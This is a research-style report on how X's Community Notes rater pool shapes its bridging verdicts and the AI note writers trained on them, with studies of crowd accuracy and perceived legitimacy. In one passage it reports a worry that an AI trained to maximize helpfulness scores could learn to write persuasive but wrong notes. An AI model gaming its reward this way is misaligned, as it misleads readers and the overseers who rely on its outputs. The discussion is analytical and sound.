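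The exact percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, some of which favour X's software. The simulated raters follow the same formula that the software fits and have only one kind of bias, which is unlikely to be true of real people. The two camps are also always the same size, so the simulation doesn't test a pool in which one side greatly outnumbers the other.

Other assumptions make the software look worse. A note counts as helpful if its true intercept is above 0.40, so a note with a true value of 0.41 and an estimate of 0.39 counts as suppressed. X designed its penalties to pull scores down, and many of the errors may be near misses of this kind. The notes' true helpfulness has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 38% of them are above 0.40. The researchers chose these values to reproduce the real mix of ratings, but nobody can check what share of real notes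 deserves publication.

The simulation also suggests that a small minority of dishonest raters could stop helpful notes from appearing. X's filter on raters stops working once there are enough dishonest raters to influence the verdicts.

### Pressure to agree with the majority

Judging raters by their agreement with the verdict may also lead honest people to rate differently. In September 2022 Twitter introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match the verdicts and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. The related helpfulness score generally counts only ratings made before a note's first verdict, so people can't raise it by copying the verdict, but they can still try to guess it.

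*Auditing the Auditors* compares ratings before and after 1 October 2022 to look for such guessing. The smaller of the two camps shrank from 41.6% to 36.2% of raters, and its members' average distance from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Newcomers could have caused this, so the researchers also followed 1,202 people who were active before and after that date. The correlation between how well a note matched these people's viewpoint and how favourably they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

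People in the smaller camp also seem to have moved away from controversial topics. The share of their ratings that went to notes on those topics fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters.

The researchers explain these patterns with a simple model of a rater who wants to be honest but also wants to match the verdict:

reported rating = w × own judgement + (1 − w) × expected verdict

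Here w is the weight that raters give to their own judgement. If w is 0.7, a rater who thinks a note deserves 0.2 but expects a verdict of 0.8 will report 0.38, so their objection looks milder than it is. The model assumes that w is lower for controversial notes, where raters seem more likely to lose influence by guessing wrong. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm recovers a note's true helpfulness when everyone reports honestly and there are many raters and notes. When people shift their ratings towards the expected verdict, the scores become biased.

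It's less certain that contributors really behaved this way. Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, Elon Musk bought the company that October, and the rater pool soon began to expand abroad. The scoring model's error in predicting the following week's ratings also rose by 76%. A poorly fitting model would weaken the measured link between viewpoint and rating even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

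*Auditing the Auditors* proposes weighting raters by their consistency instead of by their agreement with the verdict. The software would first fit the usual model and record how far each person's ratings were from its predictions. It would then fit the model again with these weights:

rater's weight = 1 / average squared prediction error

If the model is typically off by 0.2 when predicting one person's ratings and by 0.4 when predicting another's, their weights are 25 and 6.25, so the first person's ratings count four times as much. A rater who often disagrees with the majority keeps their influence as long as they disagree predictably. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, weighting raters this way reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%, and the median error by 28%.

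However, better predictions don't necessarily mean better notes. A partisan who approves of everything from one side is very easy to predict and so could gain influence, while a rater whose judgements depend on a difference the model doesn't include would look erratic and lose influence.

### A second line of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one viewpoint factor is enough by giving each rater and each note a second one. The model multiplied the rater's second factor by the note's and added the product to the predicted rating. They fitted the model to 98% of the ratings, which run from 0 to 1, and measured its typical error on the other 2%.

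| Factors per rater and note | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 |
| One | 0.3085 |
| Two | 0.2899 |
| Three | 0.2892 |

The second factor improved the predictions about a quarter as much as the first, and a third factor added almost nothing. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, a model with two factors did no better than one with none, so the improvement reflects a real pattern.

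To check whether that pattern was peculiar to a few topics, the researchers estimated each rater's two factors without any notes on COVID-19 or the war in Ukraine, then predicted how the same people rated notes on those topics. For both topics, the second factor improved the predictions more than the first. People therefore seem to differ in some lasting way that a single political scale doesn't capture.

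Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second scale as trust in institutions, because notes about Ukraine and COVID-19 have the most extreme scores on it. People in these disputes may disagree about politics and also about whether to believe health agencies or established news outlets. But nobody has asked the raters about their trust in institutions, and the second factor in the COVID and Ukraine test matched the one in the main model only weakly. Part of the scale may also be regional, since X's regional and language groups explain 7.1% of the variation among active raters.

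Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divide raters politically, the share that X published falls from 71.5% to 11.7% as disagreement on the second scale grows. When notes with fewer ratings are included, the share falls from 45.8% to 2.7%. The difference is then 17-fold instead of 6-fold, partly because notes that divide raters on the second scale attract fewer ratings, 58 on average compared with 118.

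X's single scale doesn't fully explain why these notes fail. They have low intercepts in the two-factor model too, so adding a factor wouldn't get them published under the current rule. X could require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which would be looser. Andreou and Sirivianos don't say which it should choose.

Because of the second scale, a pool can also be politically balanced but unbalanced in another way. Suppose half of the raters are on the left and half on the right, and 80% of each side trust official health statistics. Everyone who trusts the statistics finds a note based on them helpful, and nobody else does. With a global mean of 0.3, equally lenient raters and enough ratings to make the penalties negligible, the note's intercept is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5, so X publishes it. If only half of each side trusts the statistics,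 the intercept is 0.2 and X does not publish the note.

Both pools have as many raters on the left as on the right, and the note is equally accurate in both cases. An AI trained on the first pool's ratings would learn that citing official statistics wins over both sides, while one trained on the second pool's would learn that it often doesn't. We don't know which pool X's raters resemble more.

### X's check with randomly notified raters

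X has added a check that compares a note's usual score with its score from contributors notified at random. X introduced the check to make coordinated rating harder, but it also partly addresses the problem of people choosing which notes to rate. The check can block a note only if the note would otherwise get helpful status, randomly notified contributors have rated it, and their score is significantly lower than the usual one.

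The effect depends on how X defines "significantly lower". Suppose, for illustration, that a note loses its status when the random raters' score is below 0.30 and at least 0.15 lower than the usual score. A note with a usual score of 0.42 and a random raters' score of 0.24 would lose its status, but one with scores of 0.50 and 0.33 would keep it because 0.33 is above the cutoff, even though the gap is almost as large.

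It would make sense for X to accept a random raters' score below the normal threshold of 0.40, because fewer people contribute to it. For example, random raters and everyone else might like a note equally, with an average leftover approval of 0.53. If the same penalties apply to both scores, the intercept would be 0.50 with 150 ratings from everyone else but only 0.33 with 15 from random raters.

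The check can only withdraw notes, so it may reduce the number of unhelpful notes that X publishes, but it does nothing for helpful notes that go unpublished, which the simulation suggests are common. It also doesn't protect against campaigns to get notes rated as not helpful, like those on Telegram.

Notifying contributors at random doesn't make the raters representative of X's users either, because only contributors can rate notes. Community Notes' 2024 documentation, *Needs Your Help ranking*, describes notifications about notes that need ratings as a feature for contributors.

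Contributors can also ignore a notification. If those who dislike a note are more likely to respond, the random raters' score will be too low. Meng's formula applies to this smaller group as well as to the whole pool. But unlike most pollsters, X has the rating histories of many of the people who don't respond. It could compare their rater factors with those of the people who do, and publish the response rate so that outsiders could judge how random the final sample is.

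## What happens when AI note writers learn from these ratings

Gaps in the rater pool can also carry over into AI systems that developers build from past ratings. By June 2026, one such system, built by X's staff, was writing more than half of all published notes.

### From predicted ratings to a reward

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. In their proposal, a reward model first predicts how several types of rater would judge a draft note. The bridging algorithm then turns these predictions into an expected note intercept, which is used as the training reward.

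A group with no raters is excluded at the first step because the reward model has no ratings from which to learn that group's views. Suppose groups A and B are in the pool, group C is not, and the global mean is 0.3, as in the earlier examples.

| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's predicted rating | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Group B's predicted rating | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Group C's rating, if anyone asked | 0.10 | 0.70 |
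| Reward based on A and B | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Reward if all three counted equally | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Training would favour the first draft, although the second is nearly as good for A and B and far better for C. When people write the notes, a note that C dislikes appears only if somebody happens to write it, but training makes such notes more common whenever A and B like them even slightly more than the alternative.

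Recruiting a few members of C might not fix this, because the developer also chooses which types of rater the model should imitate. If the developer chooses left, neutral and right, C's few ratings are averaged with those of much larger groups.

Li and colleagues were more worried about two other problems. An AI that maximizes helpfulness scores could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or adopt a bland style that offends nobody. They suggested also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. That might prevent blandness, but the AI still wouldn't learn anything about people who never rate.

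*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, in which the community is scientists and the feedback is citations. A model learns from the citations to predict which of two items will be better received. The method has no bridging step, so a large research field could outweigh a small one.

### X's Community Writer

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, the largest system in use. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are evaluating their own product.

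The Community Writer submits notes through the AI Note Writer API, an interface that is also open to outside developers. It supplies posts that users have asked to have checked, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. A new AI writer must first pass automated checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes

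A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Of the 65 accounts that started the trial stage, 32 went on to submit notes to volunteers, and 19 of those were still active.

The Community Writer uses Community Notes data at every stage:

| Component | What it learned from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Which earlier posts got a published note | Chooses posts to write about |
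| CN Grok | What people previously found helpful | Researches and writes notes |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Which earlier notes X published | Discards weak drafts |
| Deletion Model | Early ratings and final status of earlier notes | Withdraws notes that are doing badly |

An ordinary Grok model also writes drafts, and another filter compares each draft with screenshots of its sources. Miller and colleagues don't say whether CN Grok's training used reinforcement learning or simulated different types of rater, so the training may differ from what Li and colleagues proposed. But the main components learn from the bridging algorithm's verdicts, which depend on who was in the rater pool.

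From 2 to 29 June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while receiving 22% of all ratings. It therefore used about a quarter as many ratings per published note as all other writers combined. Some of the difference comes from withdrawing weak notes before more people spend time on them.

Other developers can't freely copy the approach. Vidonne (2025) reported in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train large…* that X's developer terms bar anyone from training or fine-tuning a foundation or frontier model on its content. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues note that X's developer agreement also covers the public Community Notes files. Outsiders can study the ratings, and the ban's wording seems to allow training small classifiers, but only X's owner can use the data to train a model like Grok. A rival therefore couldn't train a frontier model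 on the same ratings with different types of rater and compare the results. A later section discusses whether it is legitimate for volunteers' unpaid work to serve one company in this way.

### How thinly rated subjects could drop out

The Notable Post Model predicts whether a post will get a published note. Miller and colleagues say that a note effectively needs about ten ratings to be published, and that 54% of notes without a verdict have fewer. The model therefore learns to skip posts that too few people are likely to see, which saves volunteers' time. According to Laprevotte, X added a second scoring model in late 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings than the core model needs, so ten isn't a fixed minimum.

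This could also turn a shortage of raters into a shortage of notes. Suppose 15% of notes in each of two languages would be published if they got enough ratings. In the first language 80% of notes get enough, and in the second only 20% do. The share published is then 12% in the first and 3% in the second. If the model skips posts with less than a 5% chance of success, it will write notes only in the first language. Volunteers in the second language will have no AI notes to rate, and the next version of the model will have few new examples of successful notes in that language to learn from.

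This is an inference, because Miller and colleagues report results by topic and type of feed but not by language. The design of the models makes it plausible. The Notable Post Model bases its predictions on the post's language, its early engagement, and a numerical summary of its text from a model trained mainly on English. The ClaimOpinion model, which helps choose among drafts and decide which new AI writers X admits, also started from an English model.

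Other details point the other way. X has opened the interface to posts in all languages, and CN Grok's prompt includes an instruction to write in the language of the post. The daily limits also partly allow for posts that few people see. Suppose an AI writer submits 100 notes in two weeks, of which 12 are rated helpful, 2 are rated not helpful, and 50 get fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. Its overall hit rate is 10% (12 minus 2, divided by 100), but X leaves out the 50 notes with few ratings, which raises the rate to 20%. Miller and colleagues don't describe a similar correction for the Notable Post Model, which counts a post as a failure if it got no published note for any reason.

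They do measure how much the model misses overall. The largest feed supplied about 24,000 posts a day, and the model passed 17.1% of them. Of all the posts on which people had written a published note, 73.4% were in this feed and 55.8% were among those the model passed. The model therefore skipped about a quarter of the noted posts in the feed. Some of these got another chance, because posts that attract more requests move to smaller feeds, where the model passes a larger share.

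To show whether the misses are mainly in small languages, X would need to publish the same figures for each language: how many posts entered the feeds, how many the model passed, how many ratings the resulting notes received and how many of those notes X published. Even then, a low pass rate could mean that a language has fewer misleading posts. A stronger test would be to let through a small random share of posts in every language, regardless of the model's predictions, and ask enough volunteers to rate the resulting notes.

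Other developers' choices also matter. Indicator reported in May 2026 that the languages and topics AI contributors published in reflected how their operators had set them up.

### The influence of the first few raters

The Deletion Model checks for new ratings every 60 seconds. It can withdraw a note after three or four ratings if it predicts with very high confidence that the note will fail, and it applies its normal threshold from the fifth rating on. So a handful of early raters can cause a note to be withdrawn before most people have seen it.

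A small group will often have no members among the early raters. If one rater in ten belongs to the group and early raters are a random selection, there is a 59% chance that none of the first five belong to it. But early raters probably aren't a random selection. The busiest tenth of raters give 61.5% of all ratings, so about three of the first five would typically come from that tenth, and perhaps more if they also tend to rate sooner.

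The Deletion Model can correct for some of this, because the interface gives it the number of ratings from raters with negative, neutral and positive rater factors. It can therefore detect when only one side has rejected a note so far. But these three groups don't capture language, age or the second line of disagreement that Andreou and Sirivianos found.

Early raters also influence later notes. One filter receives two lists: the 100 most recent published notes, and 100 recent notes that raters rejected or the Deletion Model withdrew. It discards new drafts that repeat a specific mistake from the second list. If five unrepresentative raters caused a good note to be withdrawn, the filter could discard later drafts for repeating what those raters disliked.

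### How left, neutral and right raters judge AI notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared the 1,614 notes it wrote on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. They used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, and classified raters as left-leaning if their rater factor was below −0.15 and right-leaning if it was above 0.15.

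They report that AI notes received better ratings across the political spectrum, but the advantage was very uneven. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored 0.098 higher than human notes among neutral raters and about 0.095 higher among left-leaning ones. Among right-leaning raters the advantage was only about 0.012, which is small enough to be due to chance. Their main model treats viewpoint as continuous:

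AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × rater factor − 0.190 × (rater factor)²

According to this equation, the AI notes' advantage disappears at a rater factor of about 0.55 on the right, but not until about −1.0 on the left. Raters further right than 0.55 would be expected to prefer the human notes.

The choice of sources may be one reason. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, and also cited the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes more often. Human writers cited posts on X far more often (18.7%, compared with 4.2% for the AI). Raters who distrust established news outlets may find the AI's sources less convincing, although Li and Bakker didn't test this.

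The AI's notes were also harder to read, at about a tenth-grade US reading level compared with seventh grade for human notes, but the volunteers rated them higher. Nobody has measured whether volunteers are better educated than most users. If they are, training on their ratings could make notes harder for other users to understand.

These results don't show what training on ratings does, because Li and Bakker used off-the-shelf models with a prompt that asked for sources from across the political spectrum. Only the ClaimOpinion filter was trained on Community Notes ratings. Bridging might even reduce the imbalance, because a note needs approval from right-leaning raters to get a high intercept. That would help right-leaning users only to the extent that the right-leaning volunteers resemble them.

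### How large the AI advantage is

R Street's evaluation makes the advantage look much larger. It covers 31,464 notes that 24 AI writers produced between September 2025 and March 2026. X published these notes at about twice the rate of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human ones. AI notes required 304 ratings per published note, versus 908 for human notes.

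Part of the gap in publication rates comes from comparing different kinds of notes. AI writers can only submit notes that call a post misleading, but 17.6% of human notes argue that a post isn't misleading, and X doesn't display those. If we leave them out and assume that none counted as published, the human publication rate rises from 8.9% to 10.8%, still well below the AI writers' 18.0%. AI writers also choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post.

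Li and Bakker's comparison comes closer to isolating the quality of the writing. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored about 0.02 higher than the human notes. Of the direct comparisons by the same rater, 71.0% were ties, the AI won 15.8% and the human writer won 13.2%. But X published a smaller share of the AI's notes than of the human notes (13.1% compared with 18.0%), probably because the AI's notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings.

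Both studies found that raters often thought AI notes were unnecessary. R Street gives examples of AI notes that corrected jokes or obvious entertainment. Volunteers may be especially useful here, since people who share a culture can recognise its jokes. But an AI can learn to recognise a community's jokes only if that community has enough raters to point out the mistakes.

R Street also estimates that 6,193 more AI notes would be published if volunteers rated the 7,040 that had received too few ratings. The estimate assumes these notes would be published as often as notes that reached a verdict, which is doubtful because many notes with plenty of ratings never reach one. R Street's proposal to direct raters first to notes by writers with high success rates could leave small languages with even fewer ratings.

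### Notes that AI and volunteers revise together

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, in which Grok drafts a note and then revises it using contributors' ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026. The system excludes other languages by design, because an automated check rejects drafts that aren't in English. People who rate in other languages therefore can't help the AI improve a note in their own language.

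The people who took part had also given more ratings, an average of 936, compared with 252 for people who rated ordinary notes over the same period. Their rater factors were more polarised, and about 83% had already earned the right to write notes. Raters who were already very active therefore have even more influence over these notes.

The AI adopted 37.7% of their suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. This makes sense for a fact-checking tool. However, someone who thinks a note is accurate but disrespectful to their community would have little chance of changing it by saying so.

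Revision raised the notes' scores, and the improvement was larger when very active raters had made suggestions and smaller when strongly partisan raters had. This comparison used only 285 revisions. The scores came from the same kind of rater who made the suggestions, so they don't show whether other users would have found the new versions better.

X published only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The main obstacle seems to be a lack of ratings, since half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so the AI often revised a note to satisfy one group and a different group then rated the revision.

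### Whether AI notes change who keeps rating

An AI that learns from volunteers' ratings depends on who keeps volunteering. Li and colleagues worried that AI writers would produce more notes than people could rate, and that contributors would lose their sense of ownership. Indicator warned in an earlier article that AI notes could lengthen the backlog and leave more human notes unpublished.

Miller and colleagues expect the opposite. They argue that volunteers find it satisfying to rate a note that X later publishes. Of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes, 29% were for notes that X later published, compared with 17% for notes by X's most successful human writers. But they give no figures on whether people who rate AI notes stay longer.

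There is somewhat more evidence about writers. R Street found that people continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI writing grew, and concluded that the AI wasn't displacing them. Miller and colleagues also describe AI notes as adding to human ones, and report that the daily number of published notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But the Community Writer's share of published notes was 52% in June. If that share still held in September, everyone else's published notes had fallen to about 89% of the total before AI writers arrived (0.48 × 1.86), and human notes had fallen further, since "everyone else" includes other AI writers.

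AI may not have caused this fall. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that fewer new writers were staying even before AI notes became common, and they say AI's effect on human writers is still unclear. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% worldwide in 2025, while the number writing in Japanese grew by 8%. There were few or no AI notes for most of that year, and in November Columbia Journalism Review put their share of visible notes at only 5 to 10%.

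None of these studies followed people who only rate. Some contributors dislike AI writing; in the suggestions on collaborative notes, 4.8% objected to the use of AI itself. If such people stop rating, AI notes could appear to improve without any change in the writing. Suppose 70 of 100 raters like AI notes and 30 don't. If half of those 30 leave, approval rises from 70% to 82%, and an AI trained on the new ratings would learn that the same notes had become more popular.

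X could test whether AI notes affect who keeps rating by hiding them from a random group of contributors for several months. It could then check whether that group kept rating at the same rate as everyone else, and whether the people who stopped differed in language, level of activity or rater factor.

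## Experiments on mixed crowds and on whom people trust to decide

When the people who keep rating change, what an AI learns changes only if different crowds reach different verdicts. Researchers can't tell from X's records which crowd is more accurate, but they can run experiments in which they choose the crowd, give it items that professionals have also checked, and compare the results. In other experiments, researchers ask people whom they would accept as judges, and the answers may have little to do with accuracy.

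### Small crowds and professional fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. They paid 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to each rate the accuracy of 20 randomly chosen articles. Half the raters saw only the headline and opening lines, and the rest also saw the publisher's web domain. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article online.

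All three professionals agreed on an article's category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49.3% of the time, and the average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62. The researchers then formed politically balanced crowds of different sizes and compared each crowd's average score with the professionals' average.

| Crowd | Correlation with the professionals' average |
|---|---|
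| 12 people, publisher hidden | 0.57 |
| 8 people, publisher shown | 0.58 |
| 22 people, publisher shown | 0.66 |

With 0.62 as the benchmark, the two smaller crowds were statistically level with the professionals and the crowd of 22 did better. But this comparison favours the crowd. It measures the crowd against an average of three professionals, and the professionals against each other one at a time. An average contains less individual error, so it is easier to agree with. If the professionals' scores vary equally, a fourth professional who agreed with each of them at 0.62 would correlate with their average at:

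0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.72

When four other journalists checked the same articles, their average correlated even more strongly with that of the first three, at 0.81. A small crowd therefore comes close to one professional but doesn't match a team of them.

Given one true article and one that wasn't, a crowd of 26 people who could see the publisher scored the true one higher 86% of the time. In both versions of the task, the crowd did better on articles on which the professionals agreed unanimously (90–92%) than on the others (74–78%).

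### Which mix of people does best

Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. People who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of analytical thinking also agreed with them more. However, a crowd of 26 drawn only from the better-performing half on any one of these traits was not significantly more accurate than the balanced crowd. Selecting raters this way mainly reduced the number needed to reach the professionals' benchmark, by about half.

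"Accurate" here means agreeing with the fact-checkers, so any political lean among the fact-checkers would make one party's supporters look more accurate. The gap between the parties also appeared on nonpolitical articles, which suggests that such a lean doesn't fully explain it. The sample also wasn't nationally representative, and two thirds of the participants had a university degree.

Less accurate raters do little harm if their mistakes are unrelated, because the mistakes then largely cancel out. If every rater's error has the same variance, the share of it that remains in the average of k raters is:

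remaining share = 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × c

Here c is the correlation between two raters' errors. Averaging 22 raters with unrelated errors leaves 4.5% of a single rater's error variance. If c is 0.2, 23.6% remains, and no number of raters can reduce it below 20%. People who share a party or follow the same news sources probably make some of the same mistakes, so adding people with different views can make a crowd more accurate even if the newcomers are individually no more accurate than the existing raters.

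Balance was also easy in this experiment because the United States has about as many Democrats as Republicans. Allen and colleagues warn that where groups differ greatly in size, a simple average could let a majority approve falsehoods about a minority. Bridging is meant to prevent this, at least for minorities that are in the pool.

### Fresh news is harder

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*, which used 135 popular news stories. Ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers evaluated each story within 72 hours of publication. The ordinary Americans gave 12,883 evaluations, about 95 per story.

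*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), by two members of the team, compares the studies. When a crowd's verdict was its most common answer, random and politically balanced crowds were right less than 63% of the time, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. A single professional agreed with the other professionals' most common answer 72.8% of the time. The two best machine-learning methods reached 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% on the stories used to test them.

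Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the difference. Their stories all came from low-quality outlets, while Facebook's set included mainstream ones. Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, so their accuracy was already well established. Sanderson and Tucker's participants also received the full article, which may affect judgement differently from a headline.

Community Notes is closer to this study in timing, since many notes succeed within hours, often before a professional could have checked the post. But raters on X judge notes, which usually explain the problem and link to a source, and this may be easier than judging a news story without help.

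How accurate a crowd appears also depends on which experts it is compared with. Bhuiyan and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Andreou and Sirivianos, found that crowd ratings of credibility matched journalism experts' ratings more closely than science experts'. An AI trained on a crowd's ratings might therefore learn journalists' idea of a credible source better than scientists'.

### Assigned raters and volunteers

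In both accuracy experiments, the researchers recruited the raters and decided which items they would judge. Allen and colleagues paid a flat fee of $2.25 and deliberately offered no bonus for agreeing with the fact-checkers. Volunteers on X choose what to rate and can lose influence if their ratings don't match the eventual verdicts. Allen and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to systems like Birdwatch, where letting raters choose items could also make coordinated attacks easier.

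Volunteers can also skip anything hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) identifies this aversion to effort as a risk to Community Notes. The researchers ran 2,250 posts through an automated fact-checking system to test whether the posts people considered hard to check really were more complex.

When raters skip a good note, they could keep it from appearing even if everyone who does rate it judges it correctly. Suppose a note about a medical statistic takes ten minutes to verify and only five people bother. Five ratings would usually be too few for publication, even if all five people rated the note helpful. In an experiment, a researcher could assign the note to more people.

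Assigning items to raters can be inexpensive. In Allen and colleagues' study, ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article, so 100,000 articles would cost about $90,000. Rating notes would cost more if raters had to follow links, but a developer could use a crowd rating assigned items to check whether an AI learns the wrong things from volunteers' ratings.

### Contractors, algorithms, experts and users

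A crowd can be accurate without the public accepting its right to decide. Researchers call this acceptance perceived legitimacy and measure it with surveys. Surveys can't settle whether a group ought to have that right.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested four kinds of moderator: paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and "digital juries" of ordinary users. The contractors most resemble hired annotators, and the juries most resemble volunteer raters. The 93 American Facebook users in the final sample each saw four controversial posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers randomly assigned both the decision and the description of who had made it. Participants answered five questions, such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. The combined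 score had a range of 20 points.

Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 higher than juries. Juries scored 0.66 points lower than contractors, but the standard error was 0.60, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study found no evidence that people prefer fellow users to paid contractors, although it was too small to rule out a modest preference. In their written answers, 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 25% thought contractors would carry out the platform's agenda.

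Agreement with the decision mattered much more than who had made it. Each step on a five-point scale of agreement raised the score by 1.87 points, so the difference between the lowest and highest levels of agreement was about 7.4 points. The effect of one step was slightly larger than the gap between experts and algorithms.

Bridging might therefore gain more acceptance from the notes it selects than from who rates them. If people on both sides like a published note, many will approve of the system without knowing how it works.

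### When people disagree with the verdict

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had 3,000 Americans each assess 20 imaginary panels that decided whether online content was harmfully misleading. The survey company YouGov recruited the participants in July and August 2023, using quotas to match the national population. Because legitimacy matters most when people think a decision is wrong, the researchers told participants to suppose that they disagreed with the panel's decision.

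The researchers varied who was on the panel, how many members it had, whether they had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether they discussed the content. Participants answered five questions about each panel on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average scores for the most basic version of each option, which for laypeople was a panel of three with no test or discussion.

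| Who decides | Perceived legitimacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced laypeople | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative laypeople | 3.45 |
| Users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Platform users scored 0.29 points below a nationally representative panel, 0.46 below a politically balanced one, and only 0.19 above an algorithm. The company's head did no better than a coin flip, which suggests that almost any other decision-maker could look like an improvement.

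Each type of lay panel seemed more legitimate with 30 members than with three, but increasing the number to 3,000 brought no further benefit. By this measure, a pool of a million raters would not seem more legitimate than a much smaller one. A knowledge test also made every type of lay panel seem more legitimate. Discussion did the same for most panels, but its estimated effect on the basic politically balanced panel was almost exactly zero.

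A nationally representative panel of 30 that had passed the test and held discussions scored 4.21, and its politically balanced equivalent scored 4.15. These panels matched subject experts who didn't discuss the content, while experts who did scored about 4.33. But when participants had to choose between two panels, they chose the best lay panels (67–68%) about as often as experts with discussion (66%).

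The ratings behind these averages differed by party. Republicans rated the best lay panels above the best expert panels, Democrats did the opposite, and independents rated the two about equally. Republicans still preferred experts to basic lay panels, so they seem to care about competence but distrust some people who claim to have it.

Community Notes has some of the features that participants liked. It has far more than 30 raters, and bridging is meant to balance viewpoints. But raters don't have to discuss a note before judging it, and they keep their influence mainly by agreeing with past verdicts rather than by passing a knowledge test. Most importantly, participants who read that a panel was "nationally representative" could take this as a fact, but there is no such guarantee with a volunteer pool. The closest option to a volunteer pool in the experiment was the panel of platform users,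 and even those users were drawn at random rather than volunteering.

### The effect of an explanation

People may trust a community note simply because they find its explanation convincing. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw no fact-checks, and the others saw one of three kinds on every misleading post.

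| Fact-check on misleading posts | Trust in it (0 to 1) | Increase in how misleading the post seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Label from experts | 0.59 | 7.1 points |
| Label from the community | 0.57 | 6.0 points |
| Community note with an explanation | 0.63 | 9.6 points |

Without an explanation, people trusted the community slightly less than they trusted experts, so the note's advantage seems to come from its content. In a second experiment, with 675 people, the note also carried the community label, and trust was about 5.4 percentage points higher than for the label alone in the first experiment. The gain was larger among Trump supporters (6.7 points) than among Biden supporters (3.5 points). The study didn't test expert-written explanations, which people might have trusted even more.

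Notes had a smaller practical advantage over expert labels than their effect on trust suggests. Putting either one on misleading posts also made people less suspicious of accurate posts that carried no warning, with labels having the larger effect. Overall, notes improved people's ability to tell misleading posts from accurate ones by 6.4 points and expert labels by 6.1, a difference that could be due to chance. All the notes had already passed X's bridging test, so the results don't apply to an average proposed note.

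An AI can write an explanation regardless of who supplied its training signal. If readers trust its notes because they are clear and well sourced, that trust doesn't show that they accept that volunteers should decide what the AI learns.

### Accepting an AI because of who shaped it

Many organisations expect public participation to make AI more acceptable. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found 16 organisations whose guidance recommends it partly to increase public understanding and trust. The moderation experiments can't confirm this effect for a reward signal, because their participants judged panels that decided individual cases, while raters who train an AI never see most of the notes it later writes.

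A direct test would show all participants the same AI-written notes and vary only the description of who had rated the training examples: volunteers, hired annotators, a random sample of the public or company staff. The description of the volunteers would need to be honest, since "over a million users" sounds different from "users who chose to take part, a tenth of whom gave most of the ratings".

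*In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that participants trusted an AI's decisions more when people had trained it than when automated methods had, but the method of training made no difference when a human made the final decision. The people who did the training were data scientists, so the result suggests that people value human involvement somewhere in the process, but not that they prefer involvement by the public. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) comes closer to testing that preference. Among written principles for an AI, its survey participants preferred those that drew on people's reasons and values. But the survey compared two ways of deriving the principles, rather than comparing principles from the public with principles from a company.

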